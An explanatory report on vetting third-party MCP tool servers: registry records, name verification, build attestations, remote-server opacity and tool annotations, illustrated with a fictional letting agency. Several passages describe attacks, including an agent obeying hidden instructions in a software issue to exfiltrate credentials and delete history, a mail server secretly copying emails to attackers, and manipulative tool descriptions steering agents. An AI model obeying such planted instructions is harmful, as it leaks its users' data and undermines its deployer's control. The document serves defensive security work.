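# Telling organisations what they need to know about third-party AI tool servers

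## What a tool server is and what its deployer needs to know

A tool server is a program that offers an AI agent functions it can call, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or deleting a file. The language model inside an agent produces only text, so it relies on these programs to change anything outside the conversation. Most agents discover and call tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Before then, developers mostly had to connect each model to each outside service by hand, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025). With a shared standard, one server can work with many assistants. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the MCP development kits a month, four times the level at the start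 of the year.

An organisation can write its own tool servers or use ones written by third parties. The publisher releases the server, and may be a large software company or one person with a GitHub account. The deployer is the organisation that connects the server to its agents, and it is responsible for what those agents do, even when they act through someone else's code. (The EU AI Act uses "deployer" differently, for whoever uses an AI system.) *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that MCP has turned tool integration into a supply-chain problem, because outsiders now write and distribute tools independently of the agent's maker.

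### One call, from the tool list to the effect

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to delete last year's draft budget. The application the employee is using is called the host. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls to servers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) overview gives Claude Desktop and Visual Studio Code as examples of hosts. Inside the host, a component called a client maintains the connection to each server.

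Before the employee types anything, the host requests a list of the server's tools using `tools/list`. (Older versions of the protocol required a handshake first, but the 28 July version removed it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).) The server replies with an entry for each tool. One entry might have the name `delete_file`, the text "Deletes the file at the given path", and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts, in this case a single path. The name, text and input schema together make up the tool description. An entry may also include annotations, which are optional hints that a tool is, for example, read-only or destructive.

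The host merges the lists from all its servers into one and gives it to the model. When the request about the budget arrives, the model reads it alongside the descriptions, picks `delete_file`, and writes a call with the path filled in. The file is still there when the host receives the proposed call, and the host can hold the call until a person agrees, so this is the natural place for an approval step. The Model Context Protocol specification page *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but leaves the design of that step to whoever builds the host.

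If nobody refuses, the host sends the server a `tools/call` request, and the server's code deletes the file from the disk. The server then returns a result, often one line of text such as "File deleted". The host passes it to the model, which generates a message informing the employee that the job is done.

In this exchange, the deployer has seen two texts from the server, the description before the code ran and the result afterwards. Both came from the publisher's program. The host can check that the result has the right format, but the protocol gives it no way to check that what the code did matched the description. A version of `delete_file` that first uploaded a copy of the budget to the publisher could send the same two texts.

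### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the deployer's own machine. The host starts it as a separate process and exchanges messages with it directly. The process inherits the permissions of whoever is logged in, so a local calendar tool can usually read the payroll folder if the person who installed it can. Model Context Protocol warns users that its filesystem server "can perform any file operations you can perform manually". The user lists the directories the server may touch, but that list is passed to the server as a setting. Unless the deployer confines the process by other means, the limit depends on the server's code respecting it. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, adds that such code can also reach the user's credentials and position on the network.

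A remote server runs on machines that the publisher controls or rents, and the host reaches it at a web address. It cannot open the deployer's files by itself, but it receives whatever the agent sends in its calls, and the deployer often authorises it to use an account on an outside service. For servers connected to Claude, according to Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a user's permissions match that user's access on the service. That access can still be extensive if the service holds the firm's mail.

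The two kinds differ even more in what a deployer can inspect. A deployer of a local server has the package, so it can read the code, list the components, keep a copy of the exact version, and run the server on an isolated machine to see which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. In practice this takes some effort. Kraishan harvested all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and could fetch source code for 14,353 of them, about two thirds. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 local packages at random and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs. Only 195 completed the opening exchange. Another 150 failed to start properly, 53 required credentials, and two were unavailable. Some might have worked on a second attempt, but a deployer who plans to learn about a server by running it should expect to spend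 time getting it to run.

A package that starts locally may still do some of its work on the publisher's machines. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 122,656 packages for paid advertising and found it in 52. In 27 of those, the package's own code added the paid element. In another 22, the links came from the operator's backend, so nobody reading the package could see how the operator chose them.

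With a remote server, the deployer can see an address, a tool list and the results of calls. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* that the publisher keeps the code and can replace it without changing the address. Often the deployer cannot read the tool list without opening an account. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues contacted 332,130 remote addresses gathered from directories, package code, certificate logs and similar traces, and 30.5% of them listed their tools to a caller without credentials. Of 1,000 remote entries that Wang and colleagues sampled from the official registry in October, 626 gave a usable answer to a first request and 292 demanded credentials. These figures overstate how much more open the registry's servers are, because a server can answer a first request without listing its tools.

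Remote servers are also the fastest-growing kind. A registry is a catalogue of tool servers, and publishers supply its records. Model Context Protocol (2025) opened the official registry in preview in September 2025. Afsar counted 16,548 servers there on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. In those 39 days, the number of servers available only remotely grew by 70%, to 49.7% of the total, while the number available only as packages grew by 26%. By 24 October, Wang and colleagues found 49,562 records, counting only the latest version of each. If the two counts are comparable, as they roughly should be, the registry doubled in nine weeks. The share of entries offering a remote address rose from about 55% in August to at least 63% in October.

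None of these figures measures use, since servers are easy to list and many listed servers may have no users. The official registry is also incomplete. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) reports 78,302 candidate server projects collected by June from several directories, package registries and code searches, but does not yet measure how many are really servers.

### Two differences from an ordinary software library

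Organisations have used other people's code for decades, mostly as libraries, which are packaged functions that a programmer builds into a program. Much of what they learned also applies to tool servers. A tool server's code may be hidden from the organisation using it, as it is with any hosted service. Tool servers differ from libraries and ordinary hosted services in two ways, both because a language model uses the tools.

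A programmer writes each call to a library, and a reviewer can read it before release, whereas with a tool server the model chooses which tools to call, in what order and with what arguments, as it works. Errico and colleagues stress that nobody can determine the sequence beforehand, and that this is the point of using an agent, because people expect it to try another route when the first one fails. The model also bases its choices on material that outsiders wrote. Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer asks an agent to summarise recent issues reported on a software project. One of the issues contains hidden instructions to read a file of cloud credentials, send it to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent complies, and the logs show a series of ordinary tool calls.

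Every tool in that scenario works as described, so a deployer needs to know what a tool can do even when its publisher is honest and competent. A library's user can check just the calls their own program makes. A tool server's deployer has no fixed set of calls to check, so it has to consider what any of the tools could do with any argument the model might supply.

The second difference is that the model itself reads the supplier's description of a tool and uses it to decide what to call. A library's manual informs the programmer and has no effect on the running program. According to Tounoussi and colleagues, tool servers differ from other software projects only in that the quality of the description can change the agent's behaviour. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which promotional wording, or a higher place in a list, changed which tools and products agents chose, and another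 in which manipulative words in names and descriptions made agents prefer an attacker's server. Researchers wrote the texts in those experiments, so the results show that wording can influence agents, but not how often publishers use it that way. A deployer who reads a description to learn about a tool may therefore be reading text written to make the model choose it.

Connecting two systems used to be work for engineers, who read the specifications and reviewed the security as they did it. Errico and colleagues observe that MCP lets ordinary users make the connection themselves. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, which found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and that some servers were missing from the company's central inventory. The vendor works in this market, and the survey covers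 only developers. Still, some organisations are clearly deployers without knowing it, and they have to find their servers before they can ask anything about them.

### What to find out, and who can supply it

A deployer needs three kinds of information about a server. The first is its origin, which covers who published it, from which source code, and whether the copy in use is the published one. The second is its permissions and effects, which cover what the server can access and what its tools change when the model calls them. The third is its known risks, which are the flaws and incidents already found. Four parties can each supply only part of this information.

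| | Publisher | Official registry | Independent assessor | Deployer's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | States its identity, source code and version | Checks control of a GitHub repository or web domain | Can compare a release with its source | Can compare a local copy with the published one |
| Permissions and effects | Writes the tool descriptions and annotations | Holds no tool definitions | Can read available code and call the tools | Can observe what a call changes |
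| Known risks | Can announce flaws and fixes | Does not review code or scan for malware before listing | Can publish vulnerabilities and scan results | Can find flaws in the cases tried |

The registry column contains less than the word "official" might suggest. Model Context Protocol describes the registry as a central store of metadata, still in preview, that manages names by checking who controls internet domains. Errico and colleagues worry that users will assume that listed servers have been vetted. The 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected contained no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. A deployer can learn from the registry which domain's owner registered a server, but to learn what the server does, it has to query the server or ask somebody who has examined it.

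The publisher knows the most about a tool server, but also has the most to gain from describing it favourably. Accordingly, the specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The deployer therefore first needs to know where the server comes from, because a declaration about permissions is worth little from an unknown source. An independent assessor has less reason to flatter, but usually can't see inside a remote server any more than the deployer can. Only the deployer's own tests provide evidence about its particular set-up, including its accounts and data. Those tests cover only the calls somebody thought to try, and the model may make others.

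### A mail server at a small firm

Norvane Lettings is a fictional sixty-person agency that rents out flats. It uses an AI agent to draft replies to tenants, and the office manager wants the agent to work directly in the firm's shared mailbox. In the official registry she finds Quillmail, a mail server (also fictional) from a publisher nobody at Norvane has heard of. The record consists of a one-line description, a link to a GitHub repository, the name of a package to install locally, and the address of a remote version.

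Mail is a demanding case because a mailbox alone gives an agent all three parts of what Errico and colleagues call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, content from untrusted sources and a way to send information out. An agent normally acquires these through several connections. Norvane's mailbox holds tenants' bank details and passport scans, anyone can write to it, and its purpose is to send messages. Errico and colleagues also report that an unofficial server for the mail service Postmark silently sent attackers a blind copy of every email, even though "Sends an email" would have been a true description of its tool.

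If Norvane installs the package, its technician can read the code, but the program will run with the office manager's permissions, so it can open the folder with every tenancy agreement. If Norvane uses the remote version, the server can't open that folder, but each message the agent reads will pass through a stranger's machines, running code Norvane will never see. The firm learns that Quillmail has four tools, `search_messages`, `read_message`, `send_message` and `delete_message`, only when the technician connects a test account and requests the tool list.

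## Establishing who publishes a server and which copy is running

The work starts with an inventory of the servers already in use, and even a simple count can go wrong. *Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026) describes a reader who looked for MCP servers in a company's Microsoft administration consoles in August 2026. The page of connectors for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, showed 122 MCP connections. The AI security dashboard and the application list in Defender, Microsoft's security software, both showed the same five MCP servers.

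Both counts can be correct, as Trent explains. The Copilot page lists connectors that are available or switched on. Microsoft switches its own on by default, so the total can pass a hundred even when hardly anybody uses them. The dashboard showed five because it lists only servers that Defender has already detected and classified. Neither page covers everything the company's agents can reach, and both can miss servers that developers set up in applications on their own machines.

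Trent's solution is to merge the lists instead of waiting for them to agree. Network logs can reveal unreported remote servers but not local ones, which the organisation has to find by reading the configuration files of the AI applications on its devices. Trent counts a remote server once per address and a local one once per launch command and package. Each entry should also record the server's owner and users, the devices it runs on, how it authenticates, and whether anyone approved it. The case comes from one company using one supplier's tools, but any organisation that compares a catalogue with a detection system should expect a similar gap.

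### Reading a registry record

For each server on the list, the deployer can look for a record in the official registry. The publisher writes the record as a short structured file called `server.json`. The table shows what this file might contain for Quillmail, the fictional mail server that Norvane Lettings is considering.

| Field | Quillmail's entry | What the registry requires or checks |
|---|---|---|
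| `name` | `io.github.quillmail-dev/quillmail` | The publisher controls the GitHub account `quillmail-dev` |
| `title`, `description` | "Quillmail", "Search, read and send email" | Length and format |
| `version` | `1.4.2` | A single version, never used before for this server |
| `repository` | A link to the source code on GitHub, with GitHub's id for the repository | The link must open in a browser |
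| `packages` | `quillmail-mcp`, version `1.4.2`, on npm | The package is on an approved public registry and names this server |
| `remotes` | A web address and a connection type | The address must be publicly reachable |
| `_meta` | The publisher's own notes | Size, up to 4 KB |
| `status`, `publishedAt`, `updatedAt`, `isLatest` | Active, two dates, yes | The registry writes these itself |

A publisher cannot edit a version's record after releasing it and has to submit a new version, according to the MCP Registry's *Versioning Published MCP Servers*. But the server and its package have separate version fields, and the guide only advises publishers to keep them the same, so a record numbered 1.4.2 could install package 1.3.0. The "latest" label is also unreliable. The registry normally assigns it by comparing version numbers, but a version string it can't parse always gets the label. A deployer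 should write down the package's exact version and ignore the "latest" label.

The MCP Registry's *Repository References in server.json* explains that a repository's id should stay the same when the owner renames the repository, but change when somebody deletes the repository and creates another in its place. If the id in the server's record differs from the one GitHub now gives, the link may lead to a replacement.

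Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a directory's copy of the official rules, describes the fields that the registry adds. The `status` field can be active, deprecated or deleted. "Active" does not mean that anyone has reviewed the server.

### What control of a name shows

To publish under a name that begins with `io.github.`, a publisher logs in to GitHub, and the registry grants the name that matches the account. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can use the organisation's name, according to Model Context Protocol. To publish under a name based on an internet domain, the publisher creates a pair of cryptographic keys and puts the public key either in a file on the domain's website or in its DNS records, the directory entries that direct traffic to the domain. The publisher then signs a login request with the private key. The registry checks the signature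 against the public key, so an outsider who cannot edit the DNS records or the website cannot pass the check.

The registry then checks the link between the name and the package. An npm package must have an `mcpName` field that matches the server's name. Python, .NET and Rust packages must mention the name in their README, and container images must carry it as a label. These rules, in the MCP Registry's *Package Types*, prevent people from listing somebody else's package under their own name.

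The package check has gaps. For MCPB, a format that packs a whole server into one downloadable bundle, the guide requires only that the download address contain "mcp" and that the record include a hash of the file. Fluid Attacks' *Insecure functionality In github.com/modelcontextprotocol/registry* describes a flaw, rated low severity, in the check on container images as of May 2026. When the site hosting an image refused a request because it had received too many, the registry skipped the check. Any logged-in publisher could then attach a public image to their own name.

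When everything works, the registry establishes that somebody controlled an account or a domain on the day of publication, but not who that person was. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports that 71.8% of names in the registry begin with `io.github.`. People can open a GitHub account without proving their legal identity. A domain adds little unless the deployer already knows whose it is. For example, if a server's name contains the domain of the deployer's accounting supplier, the deployer can connect the server to a company it has a contract with.

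A company's genuine server may appear under an employee's personal account, so a personal account is not evidence of a fake. The registry's interactive GitHub login currently cannot publish under any organisation's name. To do that, publishers have to use an automated workflow or an access token.

Control of an account also does not guarantee that its owner is the one using it. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports finding nine GitHub access tokens in 5,659 set-up examples that publishers had posted in the catalogue mcp.so. Five of the tokens still worked in July 2025, and anyone who copied one could have gained write access to the owner's public code.

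### What the registry leaves to others

The official Model Context Protocol registry leaves security scanning to the package registries that host the servers' files, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and to downstream catalogues, which copy its records and can add checks or ratings. Host applications are meant to read those catalogues instead of the official registry. GitHub runs one, and publishers email to request inclusion, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*.

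The MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but leave servers with security vulnerabilities in place. A removed server's record normally stays readable with its status set to "deleted", and the operator of each downstream catalogue decides whether to drop it. The MCP Registry's *Terms of Service* (2025) forbid publishers from implying a false affiliation. The terms also disclaim any guarantee of accuracy or safety and urge users to evaluate each server themselves.

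The maintainers chose this narrow role at the start. In *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry* (Gooding, 2025), the maintainer Tadas Antanavicius said that the registry would host no source code and so would leave concerns about code to the package registries. He put off code scanning and defences against malicious tool descriptions until after the first version. According to the moderation policy, the registry is a community project with limited capacity to moderate, and its maintainers prefer to keep it open. The registry working group's charter (Model Context Protocol, April 2026) gives no date for general availability of version 1 of the registry's interface.

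Critics reply that the result leaves too much undone. Kraishan argues that older package registries took a decade to add signatures, build records and automated malware review, and that the MCP ecosystem largely lacks these. He wants the registry to keep a history of tool definitions and to require new consent when a remote server moves to a different host. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out that the protocol itself does not require servers to prove their identity or the integrity of their content cryptographically, and they list server impersonation among the consequences.

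The maintainers' division of labour is reasonable for packages. npm and PyPI hold the files and already scan them, so scanning them again would partly duplicate the work. The argument is much weaker for remote servers. A record with only a remote address points to no package, so package registries have nothing to scan and the package ownership check does not apply. These servers made up about half the registry in Afsar's August count, and any checking of them falls to the downstream catalogues and the deployer.

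### From source code to the running copy

A publisher builds source code into a package and uploads it, and the deployer's machine downloads and runs that package. A change at any of these steps can make the running copy differ from the reviewed code. Four measures help rule this out, and each covers a different part of the process.

The simplest way to control which copy runs is to pin the version, which means naming an exact release in the host's configuration. Li and Gao point out that the common launch command `npx` fetches the newest release every time it runs if the configuration specifies `latest`. The code running on Tuesday could therefore differ from the code a technician reviewed on Monday. Pinning the server does not necessarily pin the other packages it depends on, so the deployer also needs a record of their exact versions. Container images have a similar problem, since a publisher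 can often move a label such as `1.0.0` to a different image. The registry also accepts a digest in place of the label, and a digest identifies one particular image.

That digest is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing the file changes its hash, so a deployer who saved the hash of the reviewed copy can confirm that the copy about to start is identical. For MCPB bundles, the publisher puts the hash in the registry record. The registry does not check it against the file, but MCP clients do before installation. A match shows that the file is the one the record refers to, but a publisher can also record the correct hash of a malicious file.

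A signature connects a file to whoever controls a signing key or identity, so what it proves depends on who signed. npm signs every release with its own key, which shows that the file came through npm but not that the project's maintainer approved it. Sigstore, a newer system, lets a publisher's automated build service sign under its own identity with a short-lived certificate, and records the signature in a public log. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that the log does not record which registry delivered the file. This matters to a company whose private packages might share names with public ones.

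A build attestation is a signed record of the automated workflow that produced a package, including the source repository. A technician can use it to check that the package came from the repository under review and not from files on somebody's laptop. Because a repository changes over time, the technician should also check that the commit, the exact version of the code used in the build, matches the one reviewed.

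Many packages have no attestation. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found build attestations on at least one release for 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of sampled PyPI packages. Even these packages may lack an attestation for the version a deployer wants. The samples were of packages that release regularly, not of tool servers, so the share among MCP servers could be quite different.

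A missing attestation can be a sign of an attack, particularly when earlier releases had one, but legitimate releases can lack one too. In March 2026 an attacker used a maintainer's compromised npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library. Such an upload can bypass the project's normal build and lack its attestation. The package manager pnpm has an optional setting that refuses any release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro tried the setting on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 16 failed to install. A single security fix, which its maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the failures.

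The setting also misses many attacks, because only 17.5% of the attacked packages in his census had earlier evidence to compare with. It flagged 17 malicious releases in a set of reconstructed attacks, but the attackers could have got 15 of them through by adding their own evidence. A deployer should therefore check which repository and workflow an attestation names, since its presence alone proves little. Comparing the full signing identity from one release to the next is too strict, because the certificate often includes the name of a branch or release tag, which can change between releases. That comparison raised an alert for 75.8% of the packages with at least two such signatures. A missing attestation is a good reason to ask the publisher what happened, but the cause could be either an attack or a maintainer in a hurry.

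Even perfect evidence of where code came from does not show what the code does. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that a signature on a release also covers any hidden routine or compromised dependency in the package. If the publisher is dishonest, the signature helps to show who is responsible but does not stop the harmful code from running.

### Where the evidence stops for a remote server

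Deployers can check hashes, signatures and build attestations only against a file they have, and a remote server does not give them one. Ordinarily, their only evidence is the encrypted connection, which shows which domain answered. Even if the publisher links to a public repository with flawless attestations, the server may be running different code.

According to the MCP Registry's *Remote Servers*, the registry never verifies that a publisher controls the remote address it lists. A publisher who has proved control of one domain may list an address on another, and several publishers may list the same address under different names. Deployers can check for themselves whether a server's name and address use the same domain. If they do, both belong to whoever controls that domain.

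The address in a record can also change from one version to the next. Kraishan found that 370 of 8,900 servers with more than one published version had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. He thinks most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the host application can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify existing users of the move.

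Remote attestation could, in principle, show what a distant machine is running. The processor runs the server's program in a protected area, computes a hash of the program as loaded, and signs the hash with a key traceable to the hardware's maker. The deployer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses that a match identifies the code without showing that it is harmless. The expected hash has to come from source code that somebody has audited and built in a way others can reproduce. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of such builds, describes that work as beyond the expertise of most end users.

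Tool servers are not close to offering even this much. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that each server publish an attestation document for the host to check before connecting, and notes that today's public MCP servers publish none. For now, deployers have only the publisher's word for what a remote server runs.

### Lookalike names, abandoned accounts and dead links

The largest measurement of identity problems predates the official registry. In June and July 2025, Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six catalogues. Four of the catalogues were indexes that linked to code elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub, and 1,379 of their links were dead. GitHub releases the username of a deleted account after 90 days, so for 212 of the dead links, anyone could have registered the old username, recreated the repository and taken over the catalogue's listing.

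Renamed accounts create a subtler version of this risk. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, so the old link still works. If a stranger claims the old username and creates a repository with the same name, the redirect stops and visitors reach the stranger's code. Li and Gao found 304 listings open to this attack but did not report that anyone had carried it out.

The official registry's rules make some of this harder. Bharti watched its records for 89 days and logged 778 occasions on which a name vanished and came back. Nearly all the records returned unchanged, probably after technical interruptions rather than because strangers had claimed abandoned names. To claim a name, a stranger would have needed control of the same GitHub account or domain. However, the registry grants a name to whoever holds the matching GitHub username, so someone who re-registered a deleted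 username could presumably publish under the old name.

Dead links are common in the official registry too. In Kraishan's August 2026 census, 2,548 of the 17,190 servers that gave a usable GitHub repository address, or about 15%, pointed to a repository that no longer existed or could not be reached. Deployers therefore have no source code to compare with those servers' packages.

Similar names are harder to judge. Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages on npm whose names differed only in an added prefix or suffix, such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many of these similarities are probably innocent, since two developers who write a server for the same product will naturally choose almost the same name. But an attacker could deliberately choose a similar name too, and a user who only half remembers the original has little chance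 of noticing.

### What the checks establish about Quillmail

Norvane's technician begins with the office laptops and finds a calendar server that one of the letting agents installed in the spring. The technician adds it to the inventory, then turns to Quillmail.

The record's name matches a GitHub account, the npm package refers back to the record, and the repository's id matches the one in the record. Version 1.4.2 has a build attestation that identifies this repository and a commit, so the technician reads the code at that commit, then pins the version, saves the hash of the downloaded package and records the versions of its dependencies. Norvane now has good evidence that its local copy came from the code in the repository.

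A search on npm also turns up `quillmail-mcp-server`, from a different maintainer, with its own valid record in the official registry. The registry's checks can confirm that each publisher controls its own name and package, but not which came first or whether the two are connected. The technician notes the exact package name so that nobody at Norvane installs the wrong one.

The remote version passes almost none of these tests. Its address is on a cloud provider's shared domain, which has no visible link to the GitHub account, and nothing shows that the server there runs version 1.4.2 or even the same program. Whichever version it uses, Norvane still does not know who `quillmail-dev` is. The profile gives no real name, company or country, so if tenants' passport scans leak, the firm has only a username to contact.

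## Reading what a server declares about its tools

Norvane now needs to know what Quillmail's tools can do, and the publisher's declarations are the quickest place to look. A server can attach annotations to its tools, using a fixed vocabulary, to declare whether a tool changes or destroys anything, whether a host can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. Nobody enforces these annotations. A server that needs an account on another service also requests a list of permissions at login, called access scopes, which that service can enforce.

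### The four annotations and their defaults

MCP has had tool annotations since its revision of 26 March 2025. Besides a display title, there are four true-or-false annotations. The table uses the definitions in Model Context Protocol's November 2025 schema. The same definitions and defaults appear in Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, which documents the Python development kit and covers the July 2026 revision.

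| Annotation | If true | If false | If absent, assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify it | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes | The tool only adds things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | A repeated call may have a further effect | False |
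| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | The tool works in a closed domain, as a memory tool does | True |

All four defaults are cautious, so a host should assume that a tool without annotations modifies its environment, may do so destructively, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external systems. The designers made annotations optional to keep the barrier low for people writing servers, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Because publishers can leave the fields blank, a deployer cannot tell from a missing annotation whether a tool is a clock or a program for wiping disks.

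`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when the tool is not read-only, so a reader should start with `readOnlyHint`. If it is true, the reader can skip those two fields and go straight to `openWorldHint`.

Software can get the defaults wrong. In the Python kit, a missing annotation arrives as the empty value `None`, and the receiving program has to supply the default. A program that only tests whether `destructive_hint` is true will treat `None` as false and handle an unannotated deletion tool as harmless. A deployer who copies annotations into an inventory should record "absent" as a separate value, because "false" means something different for each field.

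### Three mail tools

If Quillmail's publisher sets only the values that differ from the defaults, the host has to fill in the rest, as this table does for three of the four tools.

| | `read_message` | `send_message` | `delete_message` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | **True** (declared) | False (default) | False (default) |
| `destructiveHint` | Does not apply | **False** (declared) | True (default) |
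| `idempotentHint` | Does not apply | False (default) | **True** (declared) |
| `openWorldHint` | True (default) | True (default) | **False** (declared) |

The read-only claim for `read_message` is true only if the tool leaves the mailbox unchanged. Many mail programs mark a message as read when they open it, and that change would matter to a letting agent who uses the unread markers to see which tenants are still waiting. The open-world default is correct for this tool because anyone can write to the mailbox. The March post advises hosts to treat whatever a tool brings in from outside as possibly untrusted.

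For `send_message`, `destructiveHint: false` is correct under the definition, because sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing. But a sent email cannot be taken back. A host that asks for approval only before destructive calls would let the agent email a tenant's bank details to a stranger without approval. Deployers should read "destructive" as referring only to deleting and overwriting, not as a general measure of harm.

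The idempotence field matters when a call is interrupted. If the connection drops just after the host calls `send_message`, the host doesn't know whether the tenant received the email. The value "false" means that a second call could send a second copy. But as Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, annotations give the host no way to check what happened to the first call, and they don't provide a key that would let the server recognise the second as a repeat.

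Repeating a `delete_message` call does no further damage, because the message is already gone. The tool acts only on the firm's own mailbox, but that mailbox sits on a mail provider's machines, so whether the tool's world is closed is a matter of judgement. According to the March post, "external" might mean anything beyond the company network or anything beyond the local machine. The annotations also don't distinguish moving a message to the trash from erasing it permanently.

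Each annotation covers every possible call to a tool. Quillmail's publisher gave each action its own tool, which keeps the annotations informative. A single `manage_mail` tool with an `action` argument would need annotations that fit its most dangerous action, so a host could not tell from them that most calls only read mail.

Publishers had few good examples to copy. The protocol's own example server, Everything, had annotations on only one of its tools until May 2026, when *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (2026) added them to all 18.

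### What an untrusted hint is worth

A publisher who hides an upload inside `read_message` can also declare the tool read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem while reviewing the original proposal. He thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag known to be unreliable. In the same discussion, Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title, and especially those that describe how a tool operates.

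The March post describes the outcome as a compromise in which the specification labels all annotations as hints and requires clients to distrust them by default. A client can then relax this for servers it has reason to trust. The schema is closer to Hosmer's position than the post suggests, since it says clients "should never make tool use decisions based on ToolAnnotations received from untrusted servers".

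The cautious defaults strengthen Hosmer's position. Because every default assumes the worst, an annotation can change a host's behaviour only by relaxing it, which means marking a tool as read-only, non-destructive or safe to repeat. A dishonest publisher would fake exactly these claims. An admission such as `destructiveHint: true` is easy to believe, but the host should already have assumed it. A deployer who rejects unsupported reassurances therefore treats the tool as though it had no annotations.

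The main counterargument is that policy engines can use annotations. A policy engine is software that compares each proposed call with the deployer's rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The March post gives two example rules: no destructive tools without approval, and no open-world tools in a session that has accessed private data. The post argues that annotations can feed such rules without being perfectly reliable if the engine cross-references other signals. For instance, Norvane's engine might accept a Quillmail tool's read-only annotation only if the server's login doesn't permit it to send or delete.

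This works to the extent that the other signals come from someone other than the publisher, and those signals then provide most of the protection. The annotation mainly saves labour, because a company with forty servers may have several hundred tools, and somebody has to sort them into the categories its rules use. Honest publishers can do most of that sorting, so the deployer can spend its time on the claims that would do the most damage if false.

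The post also limits the argument by distinguishing hints from contracts. If safety depends on a statement being true, a mechanism should enforce it. For example, a deployer that needs to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out should use network controls or an isolated environment. According to gyorgy, in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, many people who write servers and hosts read annotations as a permission system, like Unix file permissions, when they are only statements the server's author wrote into a definition.

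The weight an annotation deserves therefore depends on who wrote it. The post says a company can base policy on the annotations on its own internal servers, but should treat those on a stranger's server as informational at best. Quillmail is a stranger's server, but its annotations can still expose contradictions, even if nobody trusts them. If the list had marked `delete_message` as read-only, the technician would have known that the publisher was careless or dishonest before reading any code.

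### Proposals for further annotations

The four annotations omit several things that a deployer would like to know. None covers whether a tool reads private data or whether anyone can undo its effects, and `openWorldHint` does not distinguish between receiving material from outsiders and sending material to them. Model Context Protocol (2026) discusses two possible additions. `egressHint` would mark tools that can transmit data out of the system, and `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving something to the trash from deleting it permanently. With `egressHint`, a host could identify `send_message` as a tool to watch even though it destroys nothing.

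Changes to the protocol go through numbered documents called Specification Enhancement Proposals. The table combines the lists in the March post and Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which founded a discussion group on the subject in April 2026.

| Proposal | Subject | Status when listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Trust and sensitivity | Draft (April) |
| 1984 | A comprehensive set for governance and user experience | Draft (April) |
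| 1862 | Checks before a particular call | Draft (April) |
| 2417 | Model preferences for tools | Draft (April) |
| 1487, 1560, 1561 | Single hints: `trustedHint`, `secretHint`, `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal (March) |

Proposal 1913 is the most ambitious of these on security. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it after their companies ran into gaps while using MCP in production. The draft code in kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* would let a server declare where a call's inputs and outputs go, how severe the outcome could be, and what sort of sensitive data is involved, such as health records or credentials. These labels would apply to both tools and results, and would accumulate during a session. Once the agent had read a message containing a passport scan, the host would treat the rest of the session as sensitive and could stop a later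 `send_message`, even if the agent had moved on to a different task.

Proposal 1862 addresses the problem with `manage_mail` by describing how a host would query the server about a specific call before making it. The server could then return "read-only" for a search and "destructive" for a deletion.

The maintainer Jonathan Hefner objected to an early draft of what became proposal 1984 because he could not see how the new annotations would change a client's behaviour. The March post turned his objection into a general test, under which an annotation probably doesn't belong in the protocol if it changes nothing the client does. It also notes that an organisation running both the server and the client can already put private labels in a general-purpose field called `_meta`. This doesn't help with third-party servers, because an ordinary host will not read labels it wasn't built to recognise.

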